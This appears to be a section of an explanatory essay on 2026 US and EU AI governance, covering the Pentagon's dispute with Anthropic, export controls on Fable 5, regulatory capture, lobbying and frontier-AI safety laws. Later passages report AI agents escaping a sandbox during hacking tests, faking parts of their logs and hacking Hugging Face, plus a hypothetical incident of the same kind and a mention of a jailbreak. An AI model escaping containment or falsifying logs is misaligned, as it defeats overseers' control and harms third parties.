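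For now, Anthropic has won under one law and lost under the other. Judge Lin's permanent injunction stops the wider boycott, but the FASCSA designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Other agencies can still buy from Anthropic. In September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

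### The summer interventions

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump's order on voluntary testing of frontier models, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under these rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The ban therefore covered foreign customers both in the country and abroad, as well as Anthropic's own noncitizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said this left it no choice but to turn both models off for everyone.

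Officials worried about a jailbreak that might let Fable 5 users find weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. According to RANE (2026), Anthropic said Fable 5 would now hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8. This suggests that Anthropic had tightened the safeguards, though it doesn't prove that Commerce had demanded it.

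The episode shows that a voluntary arrangement may not stay voluntary when officials are alarmed. The June 2 order created no licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department already had export controls. If a jailbreak did turn a public model into a capable hacking tool, a long hearing would have been a mistake because speed was important. But 18 days was long enough for the department to write down its reasons and let someone outside review them.

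The White House's pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6 is harder to assess, because pressure is not a legal power with its own procedure. An official needs no statute to ask a company to delay or change a model. If the company agrees, it may never receive an order it could challenge in court, and customers may never learn of the request. Judge Lin cites *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a Supreme Court case about an official who had allegedly pressured businesses to suppress speech. That case helps a company targeted for its opinions, but it may not help one that officials have only asked to wait a month.

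### The powers behind voluntary cooperation

An official who asks for cooperation usually has several other options, and a lab's lawyers know what they are.

| Power | What it allows | Use against Anthropic in 2026 | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Choosing suppliers and setting contract terms | The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" | The company can refuse to sell; the Constitution gives contractors some protection for their speech |
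| Section 3252 | Excluding a supplier from sensitive military systems | Hegseth used it; Judge Lin blocked it | A written finding that milder measures would not work; notice to Congress |
| FASCSA | Excluding a supplier's products from government systems and contract work | Hegseth used it; the D.C. Circuit upheld it | Normally 30 days' notice and a chance to reply; review in court |
| Export controls | Restricting foreigners' access to technology | Commerce used them for 18 days | Congress exempted most decisions from ordinary administrative review |
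| Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first; demanding information | Hegseth threatened to use it | Congress has to keep renewing it |

FASCSA's notice period would normally make it the fairer of the two supply chain laws, but Hegseth used the act's exception for urgent national security interests. Anthropic could therefore reply only after the exclusion had taken effect. An exception for real emergencies makes sense, but Hegseth used this one after months of polite emails about a contract whose terms had been in force for about two years.

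The Defense Production Act is probably less useful here than Hegseth's threat suggested. The government can use it to put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, but nobody has established that the Act could force a company to supply a product on terms it has never offered, let alone to retrain a model that refuses certain tasks.

Procurement is the mildest of these powers and may be the most effective. A $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which by March had annualized revenue above $19 billion. Anthropic had much more to lose from the threat to its other customers, because many big companies sell something to the military. Industry groups told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

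These powers also affect the voluntary arrangements. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which can restrict the models that CAISI tests. A lab that tells CAISI about a serious jailbreak may therefore give Commerce a reason to restrict the model. There's no sign that this happened with Fable 5, but a rule on how Commerce may use test results would give labs less reason to withhold information.

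### Soft nationalization

Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, described in 2024 how it expected the American government to gain control of frontier labs. It thought a takeover like the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs, was unlikely. Its argument went roughly like this:

1. Private American labs will probably be among the first to build AI that changes the balance of power between countries.
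2. The government puts great weight on staying ahead of its rivals, so it will want more control as AI becomes more important to security.
3. Buying or seizing the labs would be extremely difficult. Some belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion, which have built their other products around AI and would fight in court and in Congress.
4. The government mostly cares about particular uses, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and it can control these without owning anything.
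5. It will therefore use one policy lever after another, including oversight, security rules, limits on customers and perhaps shares in the companies. Full nationalization would be a last resort.

The group calls this process soft nationalization, which it says it is predicting rather than recommending. The events of 2026 support the distinction between control and ownership. Hegseth wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions but showed no interest in running the company. Commerce bought no shares, but for 18 days it decided who could use Fable 5.

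These disputes fit the idea of steadily tightening control less well. Hegseth went from negotiation to nearly the harshest measures available in three days, and a court then undid many of them. Commerce dropped its controls in less than three weeks. The designation also pushed Anthropic out of military work, which reduced the Pentagon's influence over the company. Around the same time, other officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the NSA was already using the model. This looks more like several agencies wanting different things than one government gradually taking charge. The pressure over GPT-5.6 fits the idea if it was a mild early form of control, but it would also fit a government that merely reacts to each new model.

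Almost anything short of a takeover would count as soft nationalization, so these cases are a weak test of the idea. A stricter version would predict that controls stay in place and that each new one goes further than the last, but nine months of evidence on that is mixed. The prediction that the government will stop short of a takeover could also fail if officials became frightened enough of superintelligence, because a government that thinks its survival is at stake can overcome many legal and financial obstacles.

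### Private vetoes and official coercion

Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Many people who dislike how he treated Anthropic could agree with that. To show that a company had a veto, officials would need an example of a lawful operation that it stopped or could have stopped, and evidence that no other supplier could have replaced it.

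Michael's best evidence is his account of a December 2025 meeting, where he says Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits. That requirement would be unworkable in a battle. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operational decisions. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and the D.C. Circuit gave some weight to that dispute. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he didn't object to the use, however, and nobody showed that Anthropic had tried to stop it. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed.

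Hegseth also told Amodei that he had many other vendors, which makes Anthropic's refusal look much less like a veto. The worry about a company veto would be more serious if only one lab had a model good enough for an urgent task, or if all the labs refused together. Publicly owned AI is one possible way to reduce this dependence on private labs.

The opposite worry is that officials can coerce a company without a statute, a hearing or a record. Anyone making this charge has to show which of these was missing. Judge Lin found that in February no law allowed the boycott, Anthropic had no hearing, and the memo explaining the decision came after the announcement. The charge is weaker against the FASCSA designation, which rests on a statute and a written determination that judges have reviewed, although Anthropic could reply only after the designation was made. In the Fable 5 case, Commerce probably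 had the power to act, but outsiders can't judge whether it used that power properly without seeing the directive and the evidence behind it.

A company can also lose a great deal even if it wins in court. Anthropic was large enough to fight two lawsuits at once, and it waited almost six months for a final ruling from Judge Lin. A smaller lab might have accepted the Pentagon's terms by the 5 p.m. deadline.

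Goldman sees the same problem on both sides of the dispute: a few executives and officials hold so much power over AI. Amodei and Hegseth were arguing about how far the military may use AI to watch Americans and to kill people, and neither should settle that in a contract. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. If Congress set the limits, they would apply to every supplier, and the Pentagon would have no reason to punish a company for asking for them.

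## Do these arrangements entrench the largest companies?

The government cost Anthropic a lot of business in 2026, so working closely with officials doesn't always help a big AI company. Many critics still expect such cooperation to favor the leading companies by making it harder for smaller developers to catch up. They often call this regulatory capture, but a rule can entrench big companies by accident, without any capture, and capture doesn't always change competition much.

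### What counts as capture

In his classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argues that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. In his view, any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new rivals, and will prefer this to subsidies, which newcomers would arrive to share. He notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new major carrier to start since 1938.

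Stigler tested his theory on state weight limits for trucks. In the early 1930s, trucks were taking business from the railroads, and every state limited their weight. The limits were looser in states where farms had more trucks, roads were better, and the average rail haul was longer. Trucks threatened the railroads less where hauls were longer. This pattern is consistent with farmers and railroads getting the rules they wanted, though states with worse roads may simply have set stricter limits to protect the pavement.

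Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to this way of reasoning. Almost every rule makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some and can always say that they bought the rule. Carpenter and Moss would ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for someone to dispute.
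2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to plausibly explain a good part of the move.

In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it got older. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of regulatory capture.

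Carpenter and Moss also distinguish entry-barrier capture, in which companies get rules that keep rivals out, from corrosive capture, in which they get rules weakened or left unenforced. Stigler was worried about the first kind. Corrosive capture of AI policy would benefit small developers as well as large ones, at the public's expense. Neither kind automatically justifies scrapping a rule, because a partly captured rule may still be better than none.

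Their standard is demanding, and they admit that it will miss some real cases. Companies do much of their lobbying in private, so evidence of intent is hard to get. But without such a standard, people can call any policy that a company likes "capture".

### Fixed costs and thresholds

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models, hire an auditor and employ compliance staff, at a cost of $20 million a year regardless of the developer's size. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue for two imaginary developers.

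| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Law covers everyone | 0.1% | 20% |
| Law covers developers with revenue above $500 million | 0.1% | 0% |
| Law covers developers with revenue above $50 million | 0.1% | 20% |

Without an exemption, the law's burden is 200 times as heavy for the small developer. A revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt that company but create a problem for developers near the threshold. A developer with revenue of $500 million and a 10% profit margin makes $50 million. Crossing the threshold would cut its profit to $30 million, and it would need revenue of $700 million to make $50 million again. Some companies would deliberately stay below the threshold or sell themselves to an incumbent.

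Lawmakers could soften this by having public testers do the work and charging each company a fee of 4% on the part of its revenue between $500 million and $1 billion. The fee would reach the full $20 million at $1 billion in revenue, and a growing company would always keep more than half of its extra profit.

The example probably understates the large developer's advantage, because the developer may already do most of what the law requires. If it already spent $15 million a year on such work, the law would add only $5 million to its annual costs, or 0.025% of revenue. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them.

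Other industries have had this problem. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's revision of Stigler's theory. Large drug companies can far more easily bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective than small innovators can, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman allows that rules like these may do more good than harm. If they do, the sensible response is to reduce how much they entrench large companies while keeping the safety they provide.

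Whoever sets the threshold has a lot of influence over which models the rules cover. Companies know which of their planned models would exceed a given threshold, and officials often don't. A company involved in setting it could push for a lower threshold to cover challengers' models, or a higher one to exempt its own. Known attempts seem to have aimed for a higher threshold. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry efforts to raise the computing threshold in the European Union's AI Act, so that the law would count fewer models as advanced.

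### Access, expertise and staff

Voluntary arrangements impose few fixed costs, so any entrenchment is more likely to come from privileged access to models and information. Anthropic's Glasswing partners, for example, could use Mythos while most of their competitors waited, so a security company in the group could improve its products months before a rival outside it. Classified briefings may give a lab a similar advantage, because it can fix a weakness that others don't know about and tell customers that it works with the intelligence agencies. Exempting companies below a size threshold would not fix this, because small companies need access more than an exemption.

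Officials also depend on companies for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognize their ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows better and can produce at will. Companies can also withhold information, as OpenAI did when it published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

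People who move between government and industry bring knowledge and friendships with them. Wei and colleagues report that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, the former minister Cédric O co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the AI Act. Mistral was a challenger, so a well-connected former official can help a small company too. The interviewees disagreed about how much these moves matter. One expected them to become nearly as common as in the defense industry once AI rules took effect, because a single line of law might decide whether a company survived.

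### Interviews, lobbying and elections

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and named the ones they thought mattered most in AI.

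| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence through universities and think tanks | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or choosing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
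| Media capture | Influence through the press | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared corrosive capture, in the form of weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were skeptical. One said AI developers had not yet made enough money from their products to think about barriers to entry. The other thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars.

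The first of these reasons is out of date, since Anthropic alone now earns billions of dollars a year. The study also measures how often people mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. But it is useful evidence that informed outsiders worried more about a lack of rules than about rules that shut out newcomers.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher conclusion from press coverage. They drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases in 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the AI Act and three AI summits. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, though, a company that makes this claim in public has only tried to influence policy. The study provides better evidence of companies' arguments than of what they gained by making them.

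Lobbying on AI has grown quickly. More than 500 organizations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as many as two years earlier (PYMNTS, *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, 2025). *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (Fakti, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, OpenAI almost doubled its spending from the year before, to $2.22 million, and Anthropic almost tripled its own, to $3.53 million. From July to September, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. A watchdog group put the three companies' total at $7.5 million, well above the $5.8 million in their filings. *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) explains that an exact comparison isn't possible because the companies use different accounting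 methods.

These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's lobbying cost less than 0.05% of its quarterly revenue, even at its March rate of earnings. A startup with revenue of $10 million could not afford to match it, so lobbying is itself a fixed cost that favors large companies. Some startups have begun to pool their money in a trade association.

Much more money went into the 2026 elections, and it came from opposing camps:

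- **Leading the Future** spent at least $54 million for candidates who favor light federal regulation. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- **Public First** spent more than $63 million, by its own count, for candidates who favor stricter oversight. Anthropic had given it $20 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), while Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of the $80 million to Anthropic.

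Their best-known fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take his cues from either company, as Fortune (2026) reported.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. These results are weak evidence of the money's effect, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Some winners also may not do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

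This spending is hard to fit into Stigler's theory. If strict rules mainly protected incumbents, OpenAI's president would have little reason to fund the campaign against such rules. The election money looks more like an attempt at corrosive capture by one group of investors and executives, which another group is paying to resist. The side that wants fewer rules also has an easier task, because a bill can fail in either house of Congress or be vetoed by the president.

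### The dispute over open-weight models

Incumbents have a more obvious reason to want limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download, because these models compete with the products they sell. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights on July 27. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The administration had already considered putting Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect cut Americans off from those labs unless they had a license.

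David Sacks, the former AI czar, blamed "companies seeking regulatory capture" for the pressure to regulate. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." Nearly 200 startups asked President Trump not to cut off the models they build on. Jensen Huang of Nvidia organized a letter supporting open weights. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not.

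Statements from people at OpenAI seemed to conflict. Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", but Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Ball also predicted that the administration would make Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use.

Anthropic answered on July 27 that it had never wanted a ban. Dario Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation (training a model on another model's output). As Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* summarizes it, his main argument is that developers who have released a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse.

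Amodei is right about this, whether or not Anthropic profits from it. But supporters of open weights value the same fact, because it means no single company can decide who uses the model. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to turn it off for everyone. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept using it.

His argument is a good reason to test powerful models before anyone releases the weights, but not to restrict a model that passes. It also justifies being stricter with open models than with equally capable closed ones, because users can strip out an open model's safeguards. The case for controls on distillation is more mixed. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities, but the controls also protect the labs' intellectual property, and advocates of open models fear they would restrict independently developed models.

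The people who allege capture have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes how an industry can complain of capture to block regulation. The charge against the closed labs also had not met Carpenter and Moss's second test by early December, because no ban had followed.

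### Security as a reason for fewer rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Abiri makes nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's, arguing that companies and politicians use the fear of China to avoid rules. Abiri calls the resulting policy, which is to win the race first and deal with safety later, the "Regulation Sacrifice." The policy makes sense only under three assumptions, and Abiri rejects all three.

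1. **A lead gained by deregulating will last.** But the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in 13 months.
2. **Rules slow innovation a great deal.** But clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
3. **Moving faster makes a country safer overall.** But weak oversight also makes it easier for enemies and criminals to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and harder for anyone to control very advanced systems.

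The best evidence for the complaint about companies is what they told the White House in March 2025, when it was preparing its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It argued that state AI laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. So for OpenAI, at least, the kind of partnership described in this history was part of a request for relief from other rules.

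Kimi K3 supports the first of Abiri's three replies, because with it a Chinese company matched the best American models within days or months of their release. However, if abilities spread that fast, American rules alone can't contain them. Much of the research behind the second reply concerns environmental regulation, and nobody knows how well it applies to AI. The third reply is probably the strongest, because a stolen or misused American model is dangerous to Americans regardless of who is ahead.

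It is also hard to show that the companies' language changed policy. President Trump, Vice President Vance and Senator Ted Cruz all had their own reasons to dislike regulation. Anthropic used the same language about China while asking for agencies that could quickly test any powerful model, so national security can also be an argument for oversight. Officials should be most suspicious of a company that cites China both to avoid rules and to have them imposed on competitors.

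### Market power and political power

Market power is the ability to raise prices or offer a worse product without losing many customers to rivals. Political power is the ability to shape what governments do, or to make decisions that governments would normally make. A company can have one without much of the other. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, about eight times what Leading the Future spent, and he could have done so even if his chatbot had no users.

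A policy can also reduce companies' market power while increasing their political power, or the reverse. If ten labs had equal shares of the market, customers would have plenty of choice, but the labs could still lobby Washington together. A public utility may have no competitors but very little freedom, because a commission sets its prices.

Merging frontier development into one national project would probably concentrate political power the most. Some people favor this because one site is easier to defend against spies, and because American labs would no longer race each other. But the few people in charge would have the most capable models to themselves. No rival lab could check their claims, and employees who objected could not take their skills to a competitor. If AI systems did most of the work, the leaders would also need fewer people to carry out their orders, so there would be fewer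 people who might refuse.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that having several labs is imperfect protection, since OpenAI was ready to sign a deal within hours. But Anthropic could at least refuse in public and go to court, whereas someone who raised the same objection inside a single secret project might have been reassigned.

Huang and Mark Zuckerberg made a related argument in July 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes both as fearing that concentrated control would empower a small group of gatekeepers, and Zuckerberg proposed making AI widely available as the remedy. Both run companies that would gain from wide availability, and Zuckerberg would be a gatekeeper under most arrangements. But their worry applies to any plan in which a few labs and officials decide who may use the best models, even if those people are sincere.

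### Reasons to doubt entrenchment

Very few companies can afford to build a frontier model, so a compliance cost of $20 million hardly matters next to a training run that costs $1 billion. This is a good reply to the concern about entrenchment at the very top of the market, but a weaker one for companies that adapt existing models or sell specialized ones, if a law covers them too. It also assumes that the frontier will stay expensive, and Kimi K3 suggests that a challenger can get there for less than the incumbents would like.

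Defenders also say that thresholds spare small companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all aim their proposals at the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe. It adds that startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than the big labs would. A threshold solves most of this problem as long as it continues to exclude small companies. Inflation, growth and cheaper computing can all push more companies over a fixed threshold, so somebody has to keep updating it.

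The technology industry's history gives some support to those who doubt that these arrangements entrench the largest companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation as a barrier against competitors. But these companies mostly faced little regulation, so they had few chances to use it this way. The paper fairly warns of more trouble from other groups, such as lawyers, health care companies and the media, which might use an AI regulator to protect themselves from AI.

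### Telling capture from sincere agreement

A company and the public sometimes want the same rule, so the company's support doesn't show whether the rule favors it at the public's expense. Cases where their interests differ are more informative.

| What to look for | Suggests sincere agreement | Suggests capture |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | The company backs rules that cost it more than its rivals | It backs only rules that describe what it already does |
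| Help for small developers | It accepts exemptions or free public testing for them | It resists measures that would make compliance cheaper |
| Private lobbying | It asks officials for the same things it asks for in public | It works to weaken the rules it praises |
| Independent opinion | Experts with no stake want much the same rule | Support comes mainly from those who would profit |

A disagreement over a Massachusetts safety bill shows how these tests work. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent testing every six months, public reports on the findings, and penalties for violations. OpenAI later endorsed a version without these requirements. Both companies could easily afford to comply with the stricter version, so both should have preferred it if they mainly wanted a barrier against newcomers. OpenAI may have wanted weaker rules, or it may have sincerely thought the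 stricter ones were badly designed. Anthropic may have sincerely supported the stricter rules, but unless the bill protected small developers, its choice is also consistent with wanting a barrier.

Private lobbying is the most revealing test and the hardest to apply. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public support it much less in private. Companies must disclose in federal filings which bills they discussed, but not what they asked for. If Congress required them to publish the text they propose to officials, outsiders could compare it with the companies' speeches.

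The voluntary arrangements of 2026 each meet part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The industry clearly acted to shape the Accord, since Zuckerberg wrote the first draft, but nobody has shown that officials would otherwise have demanded more. Policy clearly changed during the drafting of the June order on testing, since an early draft made vetting mandatory and the final one did not. Trump cited competition with China as his reason, and showing that the labs were responsible would require records of who spoke to him and what they asked for.

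## Would binding law do better?

Congress or a state legislature can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. A statute can define what the company must do and, unlike the Accord, name an enforcer and set a penalty. It can also lead to a court case, in which the company may have to produce evidence it would rather keep private.

The investigations of the Hugging Face attack show why it matters that outsiders can investigate a company without its permission. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research study the attack, but it limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need OpenAI's permission to investigate, and he sued the company on November 16, 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his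 claim that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. No court has tested the claim, and it doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

### The laws in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers have to:

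- publish a safety framework on ten subjects, such as how they test for dangerous abilities and protect unreleased weights, and then follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, including how far outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
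- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Violations include breaking the company's own framework and making a misleading statement about following it. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments to the bill that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

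New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same revenue threshold for large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to IRMI, so a victim can't sue under it. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's emergency office has no similar general power to write rules.

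Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The fines are the same as New York's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later. As a result, no state will require an audit of a large lab's compliance before 2028.

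### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to make older models comply.

The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It does not exempt developers with low revenue. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

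For a lab with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3% penalty would be $600 million. In about 26 minutes, the same lab takes in enough revenue to cover California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, turns the general duties into specific steps. Developers don't have to follow it, but doing so is the easiest way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

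### One incident under five sets of rules

Suppose a lab is testing how well a new model can hack. The model escapes the test environment, fakes part of its activity log and copies a few files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt, and the other company loses little money. The table shows what would follow in 2028 if the rules stayed as they are now.

| Rules | Who must be told, and when | What the public learns | Possible penalty |
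|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Nobody outside the company | Whatever the company chooses to say | None stated, though the FTC could pursue a false claim |
| California | Probably nobody; a reportable incident goes to the emergency office within 15 days | Anonymous totals once a year, for reported incidents only | Up to $1 million per violation if the lab broke its framework or misled people about it |
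| New York | Probably nobody; a reportable incident goes to the state within 72 hours | A yearly state report, for reported incidents only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois | Probably nobody, though an auditor might find that the lab broke its framework | Probably nothing about this incident | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office, within five days under the code for a serious cybersecurity breach, if the act covers the model | Usually nothing, because reports are confidential | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

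The entries for the states say "probably nobody" because of how California defines a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The risk has to be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
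3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

An official from the emergency office told lawmakers in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The law's exclusion for safety tests covers only deception, and only in a test meant to produce it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion by saying it covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, and the agents faked parts of their logs without being asked. A lawyer could argue that this was the fourth kind of incident, if the deception also showed a higher risk of catastrophe. But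 OpenAI's lawyers had no reason to make that argument, and the state didn't make it.

New York and Illinois would probably reach the same result. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts state law, which requires actual harm, with a June 2026 federal draft that dropped that requirement. Illinois also modeled much of its act on the other two states' laws.

A shorter deadline would have made little difference in July. The intrusion ended on July 13, so even a 15-day period starting that day would have run until July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly. A broader definition of a reportable incident could have helped much more, because OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. If the law had required a report then, officials could have asked questions weeks before the attack.

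The outcome under European law depends on whether the model is already on the market. The AI Act doesn't cover testing and development before then, although signatories to the code are meant to manage risks throughout a model's life. The Commission might therefore struggle to fine a lab for staying silent about an unreleased model. OpenAI would have had a weaker excuse, since GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, was not a secret prototype.

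General laws can apply when an AI law doesn't. Bonta is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up profits from risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000. It might instead count each customer OpenAI misled, which would make the total far higher. OpenAI told CBS News that the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

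### Early evidence on compliance

There is little evidence so far on how well companies obey SB 53, and what there is isn't encouraging. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying". Fortune (2026) reported that in February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The accusation alone doesn't establish a violation, but the law does allow the attorney general to take a company to court for breaking its own framework, which previously carried little legal risk.

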